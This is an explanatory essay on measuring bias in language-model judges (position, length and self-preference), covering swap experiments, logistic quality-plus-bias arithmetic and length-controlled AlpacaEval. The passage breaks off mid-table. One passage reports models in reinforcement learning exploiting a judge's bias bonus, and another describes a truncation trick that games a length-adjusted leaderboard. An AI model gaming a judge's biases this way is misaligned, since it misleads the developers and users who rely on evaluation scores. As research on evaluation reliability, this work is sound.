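# Telling real quality differences from bias in studies of language-model judges

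## What judge studies try to measure, and how answer quality interferes

A judge is a language model that evaluates answers, usually ones that other language models wrote. Judges are useful when a question has no answer key. A simple program cannot check whether a travel post about Hawaii is engaging, and human raters are slow and expensive. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) estimates that one GPT-4 verdict costs about five US cents, compared with about 75 cents for three minutes of a human rater's time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another.

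Judges often choose the longer of two answers, and they often choose answers they wrote themselves. These preferences alone do not show bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful information, and a model strong enough to serve as a judge may well have written the better answer. Most published figures on these preferences come from judge models of 2023 to 2025 and may not apply to current models.

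Judging takes two main forms. In a pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or, in some versions, declares a tie. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists variants with no tie option, with one, and with separate options for "both good" and "both bad". Researchers usually sum up the verdicts as a win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's answer beat the other's. In single-answer scoring, the judge gives one answer a mark, say from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single marks may miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

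Studies of language-model judges often discuss three preferences. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content merits. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own answer over another model's, whether or not the choice is right. This last definition is meant to exclude merit, so a separate term, self-preference bias, covers the extra favour a judge shows its own answers over equally good answers by others.

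### Ranking models and training them

AlpacaEval, a leaderboard described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), uses a judge's verdicts only to rank models. GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with the answers of one baseline model. Random errors mostly cancel over 805 verdicts, but a bias towards long answers does not, so it ranks wordy models too high. The bias does not change the answers themselves, so anyone who learns of it can score them again.

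Training is different because the answers change in response to the judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the judge's scores serve as rewards, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models such a reward as the true reward plus a systematic bias term. The training algorithm receives only the sum, so it will raise the bias term if that is easier than raising the true reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) observed this after adding a known bonus to a judge's score, for instance for self-praise. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept climbing while the score without it stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to exploit the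 bonus.

Which mistakes spread? Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 training runs in which models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or to say "I don't know". Where a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the trained model memorised that answer for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Mistakes about a whole kind of question behaved quite differently. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on those verdicts, then refused 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions that never appeared in training. (When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right.)

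The form of an answer also generalizes. Models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave long answers to new questions in 8 of 8 runs. This is the worrying result for length bias, because a preference for length can apply to any prompt. The models were small and the questions short, so the exact figures may not hold for a large model that writes essays.

Self-preference seems less pressing when a judge's feedback is used to train a model. Saito and colleagues point out that both answers in a pair then usually come from the model being trained, so the judge can't favor one model's answer over another's.

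### Quality plus bias

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, give a simple model of what goes on in a comparison. Every answer has a true quality. The judge's score for the answer is approximately that quality plus the judge's bias towards the answer. When the judge compares answers A and B, two differences matter: the quality gap (A's quality minus B's) and the net bias (the judge's bias towards A minus its bias towards B). A standard formula for contests, the Bradley-Terry model, turns their sum into a probability:

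probability of choosing A = σ(quality gap + bias), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ gives 50% when the sum is 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2, and 27% at −1.

Now take a judge that compares its own answers with another model's and picks its own 73% of the time. For simplicity, let the quality gap be the same on every prompt. The sum of gap and bias must then be 1. But many pairs of numbers add up to 1:

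| Quality gap | Bias | Judge picks its own answer | An unbiased judge would pick that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 73% | 82% |

If the gap is 1 and the bias is 0, the judge is fair and writes better answers. If the gap is 0 and the bias is 1, the answers are equally good and the judge's whole lead comes from favouring its own. If the gap is 1.5 and the bias is −0.5, the judge underrates its own answers, which should win more often than they do.

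A million comparisons would estimate the 73% very precisely, but they would not show how much of it comes from a quality gap and how much from bias. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of that kind could not recover the quantity. Single-answer scoring has the same problem, because a judge's higher average mark for its own answers is also a quality difference plus a bias. Separating the two requires outside information, such as a separate measure of quality or a pair of answers known to be equally good.

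A judge that gives its own answers a win rate above 50% may still be biased against them. Chen, Wang and colleagues assume that a judge's bias towards its own answers is positive, but in one of their comparisons Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while a panel of other models gave the same answers 54.5%. If the panel is right, the judge slightly underrated its own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) defines the bias to include both judges that favour their own outputs and judges that disfavour them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) offers some experimental support for a negative bias. Ten models judged sets of story constraints picked from a common pool, so writing style could not reveal who had made each selection. When the judges did not know who had made each selection, self-preference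 vanished, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controls for quality and the judges' severity.

The model simplifies in three ways, and accounting for them would not make it any easier to separate quality from bias. Real quality gaps vary from prompt to prompt, and an observed win rate averages over them. The model also treats quality as one number, which is doubtful for a travel post. Finally, a real judge might rely on length only when it cannot otherwise tell two answers apart, in which case its bias would depend on the quality gap.

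Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is in fact better and harmful when it is worse. They argue that earlier studies could not tell the two apart because tasks like conversation and summarization have no objective standard.

These labels apply to single verdicts, though, while bias is a tendency of the judge, so a verdict's label doesn't show whether the judge is biased. If a judge has no bias and its own answer is worse by 1, it will still pick that answer 27% of the time by mistake, and each of those verdicts counts as harmful self-preference. If its own answer is better by 1 and its bias is 2, it will pick that answer 95% of the time, and all of those verdicts count as legitimate even though the judge is heavily biased. This is why *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026)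 defines the bias as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer by another model.

### Three questions that studies run together

Researchers can test whether a judge favours a feature of an answer, whether the answer's quality justifies that preference, and whether the preference is stronger than a human's. Studies often report evidence on one of these questions as though it settled another.

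Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers that a single model, Vicuna-7B, had written to three creative prompts. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large. Saito and colleagues say this does not show a bias, because the longer answers may have been better and the study had no true verdicts to check against. They then turned to a dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 mostly agreed with the human rater when the rater had chosen the longer answer, and agreed much less when the rater had chosen the shorter one. This comparison helps test whether GPT-4 favours length more than people do, but it can't show whether the people, who also leaned towards length, were right.

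Saito and colleagues accept human verdicts as the standard, because a judge that replaces human raters in training need only reproduce their verdicts. This standard can hide biases that the judge shares with people. If human verdicts in the model also follow quality plus bias, then comparing the judge with humans cancels the quality gap and leaves the judge's bias minus the human bias. A judge with a length bias of 1 would therefore appear to have no length bias when compared with people whose length bias is also 1.

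Recent work tends to answer only one of the questions. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that in one set of medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. This is good evidence that the judges favoured longer answers, but it doesn't show whether those answers were better. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) compares model scores with human scores on questions about code. The difference between the two correlated only weakly with answer length (r = 0.179, or about 3% of the variance), so on that task the judges favoured length about as much as the human panel did.

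A judge's overall agreement with people is a poor substitute for measuring its biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds length bias in three of the four judge models it tests, but not in Skywork, and warns that selecting judges by agreement rates can hide such quirks.

A judge's agreement with humans may not last, either. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first because people showed similar biases in the data they had analysed. Once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, model builders could exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers in ways that human raters would probably not have rewarded.

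An early comparison with human judgments was inconclusive about self-preference. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers declined to say whether the bias exists because they had so little data.

### Length as confounder and as mediator

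Two terms from causal inference describe how quality gets mixed up with the features that judges seem to like. A confounder causes both the feature and the verdict, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. A mediator is something that a cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome.

A judge with no length bias can still prefer the longer of two answers. Suppose one legal memo has 400 words and another has 900. The author of the longer memo may have put more work into it, making it both longer and more accurate. A judge who cares only about accuracy will choose that memo, and would still choose it if someone cut 300 words of repetition. Effort is the confounder here, and length is only a sign of it. If someone instead adds two paragraphs to the short memo about an exception the client needs to know, the added length rightly changes the verdict because it provides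 useful content. That content is a mediator between length and verdict. Length bias is a change in the verdict caused by extra words that add no useful content.

Dubois and colleagues call length a confounder when they worry that it predicts human preference now but may stop doing so once developers optimize for it. They also call it an "undesirable mediator" when they trace the path from the choice of model, through the length of its answers, to the verdict. Both terms are reasonable, but "undesirable" assumes that length should not affect the verdict. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) observes that more informative answers are usually longer. An adjustment that sets all lengths equal can therefore discount useful information along with padding.

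The effect of authorship is no easier to isolate, because the model that wrote an answer can affect the verdict through the answer's quality or through a style the judge favors. Zheng and colleagues saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

The same difficulty arises when the judges are human experts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal work at three intended levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to compare the results. In 99.3% of the pairs, the better output was also longer. For 300 comparisons, they then generated a new version of the weaker output that was longer than the excellent one, and the excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If this changed only which output was longer, length accounts for 13.3 points (half the fall) of the original 20.3-point lead over chance,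 or about two thirds. This estimate is uncertain, and the share of the lead due to everything else could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. Yang and colleagues do not call the 13.3 points a bias, because the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, and writing to a word target may have changed their quality in other ways.

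## Why position bias can be isolated and length and self-preference bias cannot

An experiment can separate bias from quality if it meets three conditions:

1. The researcher can change the suspect feature and nothing else.
2. The researcher knows in advance how an unbiased judge would respond to the change.
3. The researcher can make the change for every item, so the result doesn't rest on an unusual few.

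Swapping the order of two answers meets all three conditions. The judge reads the same two texts in either order. The better answer is still better when it comes second, so an unbiased judge picks it just as often. Any two answers can be swapped. Researchers don't need to know which answer is better, because the quality gap is the same in both orders and cancels out when the two orders are compared.

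### The arithmetic of a swap

Suppose a judge chooses answer A 70% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second. A judge without position bias would choose A at the same rate in both orders, so the 20-point difference is the order effect. If coming first helps A as much as it helps the other answer, the order effect adds 10 points when A is first and subtracts 10 when A is second. Without the order effect, the judge would then choose A 60% of the time, the midpoint of the two rates.

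That 60% is free of position bias, but it still combines the quality gap with any other bias.

Some studies report how often the judge picks the answer that comes first. Across both orders, ignoring ties, a judge with no position bias does this exactly half the time. The judge in the example picks the first answer 70% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when the other answer does, or 60% overall. This is 10 points above one half, which is half of the 20-point order effect.

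### What the swap experiments found

Zheng and colleagues ran the test in 2023 on MT-Bench, their set of 80 questions on subjects from creative writing to coding. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers would be very similar, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Prompt | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured first answer | Favoured second answer |
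|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | default | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | assistants renamed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | default | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | assistants renamed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | default | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | assistants renamed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% |

(The remainder are replies in the wrong format.)

The default prompt calls the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", so swapping them changes each answer's name as well as its position. When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 no longer favoured the first answer, and they concluded that it had a bias for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's results hardly changed. A swap therefore isolates position only if the researcher also controls for the names.

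The same judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, presumably because they could detect that the texts matched. Using identical answers as a simpler test would therefore not have revealed any position bias in these judges.

The largest early study, *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a benchmark of software-development tasks, and collected over 150,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, the share of pairs in which a judge chose the same answer after the order was swapped ranged from 57% (Claude-3-Haiku and Gemini-1.0-pro) to 82% (GPT-4 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet). The direction of the bias also varied between benchmarks. Shi and colleagues scored it from −1, for a judge that always picks the first answer, to 1, for one that always picks the second. Claude-3.5-Sonnet showed almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench,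 with a score of 0.01, but leaned towards the second answer on DevBench, with a score of 0.22.

Newer judges vary just as much. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026 and measured how far each judge's rate of picking the first answer was from 50%. The distance was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 (which OpenAI had released that March), 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. If we again ignore ties, the order effect is twice that distance, or about 17 points for GPT-5.4 and 38 for Qwen 3 8B.

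A judge that shows little position bias on one benchmark may show much more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from one half on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, its verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 pairs. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of those pairs and the first both times in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary on SummEval, by 273 pairs to 27, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions of mixed kinds.

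An average can also hide effects that run in opposite directions on different items. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined a related problem, the order of the criteria in a scoring rubric. Averaged over items, GPT-OSS-120B had the least position bias of the judges tested, but using one fixed order instead of balancing the orders still changed the top-ranked answer for 21% to 38% of prompts.

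### Telling an order effect from random inconsistency

When a judge reverses its verdict on a single pair after the two answers are swapped, the cause may be position bias, or the verdict may be so unstable that it would have changed on a second run in the same order. One swap can't distinguish between these explanations.

Over many pairs the reversal rate gives some help. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, consider a judge that has a preferred answer and picks it with probability p each time, regardless of order. It reverses when it picks the preferred answer once and the other answer once, which happens with probability

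2p(1 − p).

This is never more than 50%, so a higher reversal rate can't come from this kind of noise alone. Now take a judge that ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q. It reverses with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

which is above 50% for any q other than one half.

Awuni and colleagues measured four open-weight judges on 194 prompts. Gemma 2 reversed on 78.8% of pairs and Yi 1.5 on 53.4%. Both rates are above 50%, the limit for a judge with no order effect, so both judges must have had one. If only position affected its verdicts, Gemma would pick the first answer about 88% of the time. Llama 3.1 (47.3%) and Qwen 2.5 (42.1%) fell below the limit, so their reversal rates don't show whether they had an order effect.

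The direction of the reversals is a more sensitive sign of position bias than how often they occur. A judge that is only unsure picks the first answer both times with probability p(1 − p), and the second both times with the same probability, so noise produces the two kinds of reversal about equally often. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 reversed on only 35% of pairs, well under 50%, but it favoured the first answer on 30% and the second on 5%. Noise alone would hardly ever produce such an uneven split over 80 questions.

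This still gives only the judge's average lean toward one position. To learn whether order matters for a particular pair, the researcher has to test that pair repeatedly. Suppose the judge compares A and B ten times in each order. If A wins all ten when it comes first and none when it comes second, position decides the verdict. If A wins five out of ten in each order, the results show no sign of an order effect and the verdict is random. Testing the pair only once in each order could have produced the same reversal in either case.

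To check their swap results, Shi and colleagues gave each judge a sample of identical queries three times, with the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) at 1. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its most common verdict 97% of the time. With three repeats, this means that two runs of the same query disagreed at most about 6% of the time. GPT-4 changed its choice on 18% of pairs when the order changed, so most of those reversals were not random. The result for Claude-3-Haiku is less clear. It gave its most common verdict 89% of the time, which allows disagreement of up to about 22% between identical queries. Its reversal rate was 43%, so up to half of its apparent position bias could be noise.

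Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of answers to 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. The pairs were chosen to be close in quality. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority, and it took 11 trials for a majority vote to match the 50-trial result with 95% probability. The order of the two answers varied at random from trial to trial, so the 13.6% includes both noise and order effects. Separating them requires tallying the verdicts for each order.

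Repeating a comparison is no substitute for swapping the order of the answers, because a judge that always picked the first answer would score a perfect 1 for agreement with itself. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two most position-biased judges that Norman and colleagues tested, both scored above 0.95 for self-agreement on repeated runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) always puts the reference answer first in its main comparisons, so extra runs cannot remove a position preference from them.

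### Why the size of the effect depends on the pair

Position affects the verdict most when the answers are close in quality. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of pairs when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, and on 98.8% when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

The order effect can shrink as the quality gap grows, even if the judge's bias stays the same. In the logistic model of quality plus bias, suppose that coming first adds 1 to the sum and coming second subtracts 1. If answers A and B are equally good, the judge has a 73% chance of picking A when it comes first and a 27% chance when it comes second, an order effect of 46 points. If A is better by 3, the chances are 98% and 88%, an effect of 10 points. With the larger gap, the judge usually picks A in either order, so the same bias changes fewer verdicts.

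Shi and colleagues report a strong relation between the quality gap and consistency across their 15 judges. Part of that relation is built into their measure, because they estimate the gap from the judges' own win rates and count every inconsistent pair as a tie. A judge that reversed on every pair would give both models a win rate of 50%, so the estimated gap would be zero however different the answers were. The comparison with LLaMA-13B is better evidence, since human voters also rated that model far below GPT-3.5.

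The size of an order effect therefore depends on the pairs as well as the judge. Near-identical answers, like those in the 2023 table, will overstate the effect on a typical leaderboard, and pairs with a large quality gap can hide it entirely. *Pinned and Still Unstable* ran a swap check on answers from Gemini Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, but acknowledges that a consistent preference for the better answers could have masked a position effect.

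A judge can also be consistently wrong. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 86% of maths and coding questions, but on only 36% of humanities questions. Yet Zheng and colleagues note that judges were often wrong about maths and coding.

### What averaging the two orders removes

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. The 60% in the opening example was such an average, and it assumed that coming first helps both answers equally. Suppose instead that the judge would pick A 55% of the time if position had no influence, and that coming first adds 15 points for A but only 5 for the other answer, perhaps because A has a striking opening that affects how the judge rates the answer after it. The judge then picks A 70% of the time when A is first and 50% when A is second, exactly as before. The average is again 60%, but it is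 now 5 points too high. More swaps would not reveal the error, because every comparison presents the answers in some order.

Even a symmetric bias can distort the average. In the logistic model, suppose A is better by 2, and position adds 2 when A is first and subtracts 2 when A is second. A then wins 98% of the time when first and 50% when second, for an average of 74%. Without position bias it would win 88%. Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of first place but pulls the result towards 50%. With enough repeats to estimate both rates, the researcher can convert them back to the logistic scale (4 and 0), average them to get 2, and recover the 88%.

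Combining single verdicts loses information in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and call every inconsistent result a tie. Chen and colleagues, in their work on legitimate and harmful self-preference, also call two opposite verdicts a tie, but if the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other, they count a win where Zheng and colleagues would count a tie.

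Counting a pair as a tie when the judge's verdict reverses with the order of the answers can hide other biases. Awuni and colleagues looked for extra support that judges give to models from their own family, such as a Qwen judge favouring Qwen answers. They found 6.7 points of it after averaging the two orders, and 21.1 points among pairs on which the judge was consistent. They don't treat the larger number as a correction, because the consistent pairs are a selected group in which some judges appear far more often than others. But the 6.7 points exclude any family preference on the reversed pairs, because averaging turned those pairs into ties.

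Assigning the order at random requires only one verdict per pair, and the advantage of being shown first averages out over many pairs. That advantage still affects each individual verdict, which matters if someone wants to use the verdict to label a training example.

### Why length fails the test

A researcher can't add words to an answer without changing something else, because the new words either add content or repeat it, and repetition makes the answer less concise. Trying to edit only an answer's length or style is still useful, but it changes the text, whereas swapping the order of two answers leaves both texts the same.

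The larger problem is that nobody knows how often an unbiased judge would pick the longer answer. Suppose a judge compares an original answer with a padded version, in both orders, and picks the padded one 45% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether the judge is biased towards length or against it, because an unbiased judge's rate depends on how the padding affects the answer's quality. If the padding is harmless, an unbiased judge would pick the padded version 50% of the time, so this judge has a 5-point bias against length. If the padding makes the answer tedious, the unbiased rate might be only 20%, which would mean a 25-point bias towards length. If the padding includes a helpful explanation, the unbiased rate might be 70%, which would mean a 25-point bias against length.

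A plausible edit is also not available for every answer. To test judges with repetitive padding, Zheng and colleagues used 23 answers that contained numbered lists, because a list can be rephrased and repeated without adding information. There is no obvious way to do the same with a short poem or a proof with no spare steps.

In their audit, Norman and colleagues measured position bias by changing the order of the answers and recording what happened. For length, they only calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they concluded that verbosity bias is small. But a correlation near zero doesn't show that a judge is unbiased, because the correlation an unbiased judge would produce depends on whether the longer answers are better. If the longer answers in MT-Bench tend to be better, an unbiased judge should show a positive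 correlation, and a judge with none may be underrating them. If they tend to be worse, a judge with a near-zero correlation may be biased towards length.

### Why authorship fails the test

Most studies of self-preference use blind judging, in which the judge sees the question and the two answers but not who wrote them. The following argument applies to any study that uses this method.

1. Under blind judging, the judge's input consists of the instructions, the question and the text of the answers.
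2. If two models write exactly the same string, the input is the same whichever of them wrote it.
3. A judge with fixed settings has the same chance of each verdict whenever its input is the same.
4. So changing the author while keeping the text fixed can't change the judge's preferences.
5. Any self-preference under blind judging must therefore work through features of the text that differ between authors.
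6. Some of those features may be part of what makes an answer good.
7. So evidence that a judge favours the features of its own answers doesn't by itself show that it is biased.

Steps 1 to 5 hold almost by definition. A model may recognise its own writing, but it can only do so from the text, so recognition is one of the routes that step 5 allows. An exception would be a judge that still had its own earlier answer in the conversation, because the judging would not be blind. Telling the judge who wrote an answer also breaks step 1, so experiments with author labels instead test how the judge reacts to the label.

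The argument depends mainly on step 6. Suppose a judge writes in short paragraphs with a worked example in each, and prefers answers that do the same. If readers understand such answers better, the judge may be right to prefer them, and it may have learned to write that way for the same reason. The judge would give the same verdicts if readers gained nothing from this style, but its preference would then be a bias that happens to favor its own answers.

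So the argument doesn't show that self-preference bias is unreal. It shows that the clean experiment is useless: with the text held fixed, even a severely biased judge will respond exactly as an unbiased one does. To see any effect the researcher must compare different texts, and then the right verdict is unknown again. (Identical answers are also rare for anything longer than a phrase or a number.)

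The best-studied candidate for such a feature is familiarity, or how predictable a text is to the judge. Awuni and colleagues had each judge compute the probability of every word or word fragment in the first 400 characters of each answer it judged. No judge saw its own answers, but judges assigned about twice the probability, on average, to words and fragments in answers from their own model family as to those in other answers. When the researchers added this measure to a regression that already controlled for estimated quality and length, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

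Awuni and colleagues do not conclude from this that most family preference is a bias towards familiar text, because a common cause could make an answer both easier to predict and better. A clear, conventional explanation may well be both. They suggest changing how predictable an answer is while holding its quality fixed, but an edit that changes predictability may also change quality, just as adding words may.

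## Adjusting win rates for length by regression

A researcher can adjust win rates for length statistically, without rewriting the answers. Regression estimates how the chance of winning varies with length, and the researcher subtracts that part from the win rate. If quality also varies with length, this subtracts real quality differences along with any bias.

Saito and colleagues, who warned that the longer answers GPT-4 preferred might simply be better, plotted the raw relationship between its verdicts and the difference in word count. The curves for their three prompts had different shapes. On two prompts, the preference for longer answers grew smoothly with the difference, while on the third the verdicts varied a great deal when the lengths were close. They noted that this makes it hard to adjust for length afterwards without knowing the curve for the prompt in question.

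They also used the dataset of human preferences to propose a score for length bias. The score is how often the judge disagreed with the human rater when the rater chose the shorter answer, minus how often it disagreed when the rater chose the longer one, with both expressed as rates. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

A judge with no bias can also score well above zero. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and raters pick the better answer 80% of the time regardless of length. Raters are then wrong in 37% of the pairs where they choose the shorter answer and 10% of the pairs where they choose the longer one. A perfect judge disagrees with raters only when they are wrong, so it scores 0.37 − 0.10 = 0.27. A less accurate judge without bias would score lower, so GPT-3.5, presumably the weaker judge, probably did favour longer answers more than GPT-4 did.

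### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

Dubois and colleagues built the best-known adjustment of this kind. It answers a hypothetical question: what would a model's win rate be if its answers had the same length as the baseline's? They take the judge's verdicts on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and fit a logistic regression. Slightly simplified, its formula is

probability that the judge prefers the model = σ(θ + φL + ψγ),

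where σ is the logistic function from the model of quality plus bias.

θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, which is the same on every instruction.

L measures how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues divide the difference in length by its standard deviation and apply the tanh function, which levels off at 1 and −1, so increasing an already large difference changes L little. The coefficient φ, which they estimate separately for each model, is the strength of the link between length and winning.

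γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, which they estimate once from all the models on the leaderboard, and ψ lets a model's advantage vary with that difficulty. This last term mainly makes the other estimates more precise. The baseline may do badly on coding questions, for example, however long the answers are.

The length-adjusted win rate is the average of the fitted regression's predicted probabilities with L set to zero on every instruction. Suppose that on some instruction θ is 0.5, φL is 1 and the instruction term is zero. The judge then has an 82% chance of preferring the model, which falls to 62% when L is set to zero.

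The adjusted number still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%. Dividing a win rate by length would break both properties. Because Dubois and colleagues fit the regression separately for each model, adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

### What the adjustment changed

Dubois and colleagues tested whether a model could raise its score just by writing more. They told each model to answer either as concisely as possible while still giving the necessary information, or in as much detail as possible.

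| Model | Raw win rate, concise | Raw win rate, verbose | Raw gain | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, verbose | Length-controlled gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview (the baseline) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 0.2 |

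The adjustment shrank the range of win rates from 41 points to 10 for the baseline model and almost to zero for Mixtral. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points between the concise and the verbose prompt, compared with 15 before the adjustment. Averaged over models, the variation relative to each model's typical score fell from 25% to 10%.

The remaining 12 points could be length bias that the regression did not remove, or Claude's concise answers could be worse. The test can't separate these explanations, because an instruction to give more detail may change the quality of an answer as well as its length. Low variation is also a weak standard by itself, since a metric that gave every model 50% would have no variation.

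Adjusting for length moved models with short answers up the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model from Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, lost eight places as its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

Dubois and colleagues then compared the rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Over 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with the length adjustment. A bootstrap test of the improvement, which repeats the comparison on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

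If the improvement were certain, it would suggest that the judge had favoured length more than Arena voters did. It still would not prove that the adjustment removed only bias, because the voters may like length too.

### Why padding and useful content look the same

Suppose a model's answers match the baseline's in length and quality on half the instructions. On the other half, the model adds a worked example, which makes its answer longer and raises its quality by 2 on the logistic scale. An unbiased judge picks the model 50% of the time on the first half and 88% on the second, for a win rate of 69%. Because the model wins more when its answers are longer, the regression attributes the whole advantage to length. The length-controlled win rate is therefore 50%, which leaves out the real improvement from the worked examples.

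If the worked examples were replaced with padding, and the unbiased judge with one that adds 2 for length, the verdicts and lengths would stay the same. The regression would again give 50%, but this time 50% would be the right measure of quality.

Both results correctly answer the hypothetical question about equal lengths, but it is a mistake to read that answer as a measure of quality. AlpacaEval's regression separates the part of the win rate that goes with length from the part that doesn't, and quality can be in either. *SP²DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preference pairs, instead describes the regression as separating quality effects from length effects when explaining its own scores. Dubois and colleagues themselves say they assume, for simplicity, that the user wants to compare answers as if they had the same length.

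The regression can also remove too little length bias. If a model rambles when it doesn't know the answer, its longest answers will often be its worst. A judge that favours length may still reject many of these answers, so φ comes out too low. Part of the judge's length bias then stays in θ, where it looks like a strength of the model.

The regression also uses a single φ per model for all 805 instructions. If a judge's preference for length differs between a travel post and an email to a professor, as Saito and colleagues' curves suggest, the adjustment is too large on some prompts and too small on others. These errors may not cancel when researchers compare two models.

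### Cheating by truncation

A developer who knows about the adjustment can exploit it. Dubois and colleagues describe an attack in which the developer cuts every answer to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model then loses whenever its answer is short and wins whenever the lengths match, so an ordinary regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do very well at equal length. When they did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

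Their defence is regularization, which penalizes large values of φ during fitting. The regression then attributes poor results to θ first and uses length only to account for what remains. This cut the truncated model's score to 12.2%, still more than three times its raw win rate. Dubois and colleagues found that the penalty had no noticeable effect on the scores of ordinary models.

They also compared their method with two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate is the average of the model's win rate on instructions where its answer was longer and its win rate on those where it was shorter. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

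| Metric | Points gained by truncation | Variation across verbosity prompts | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
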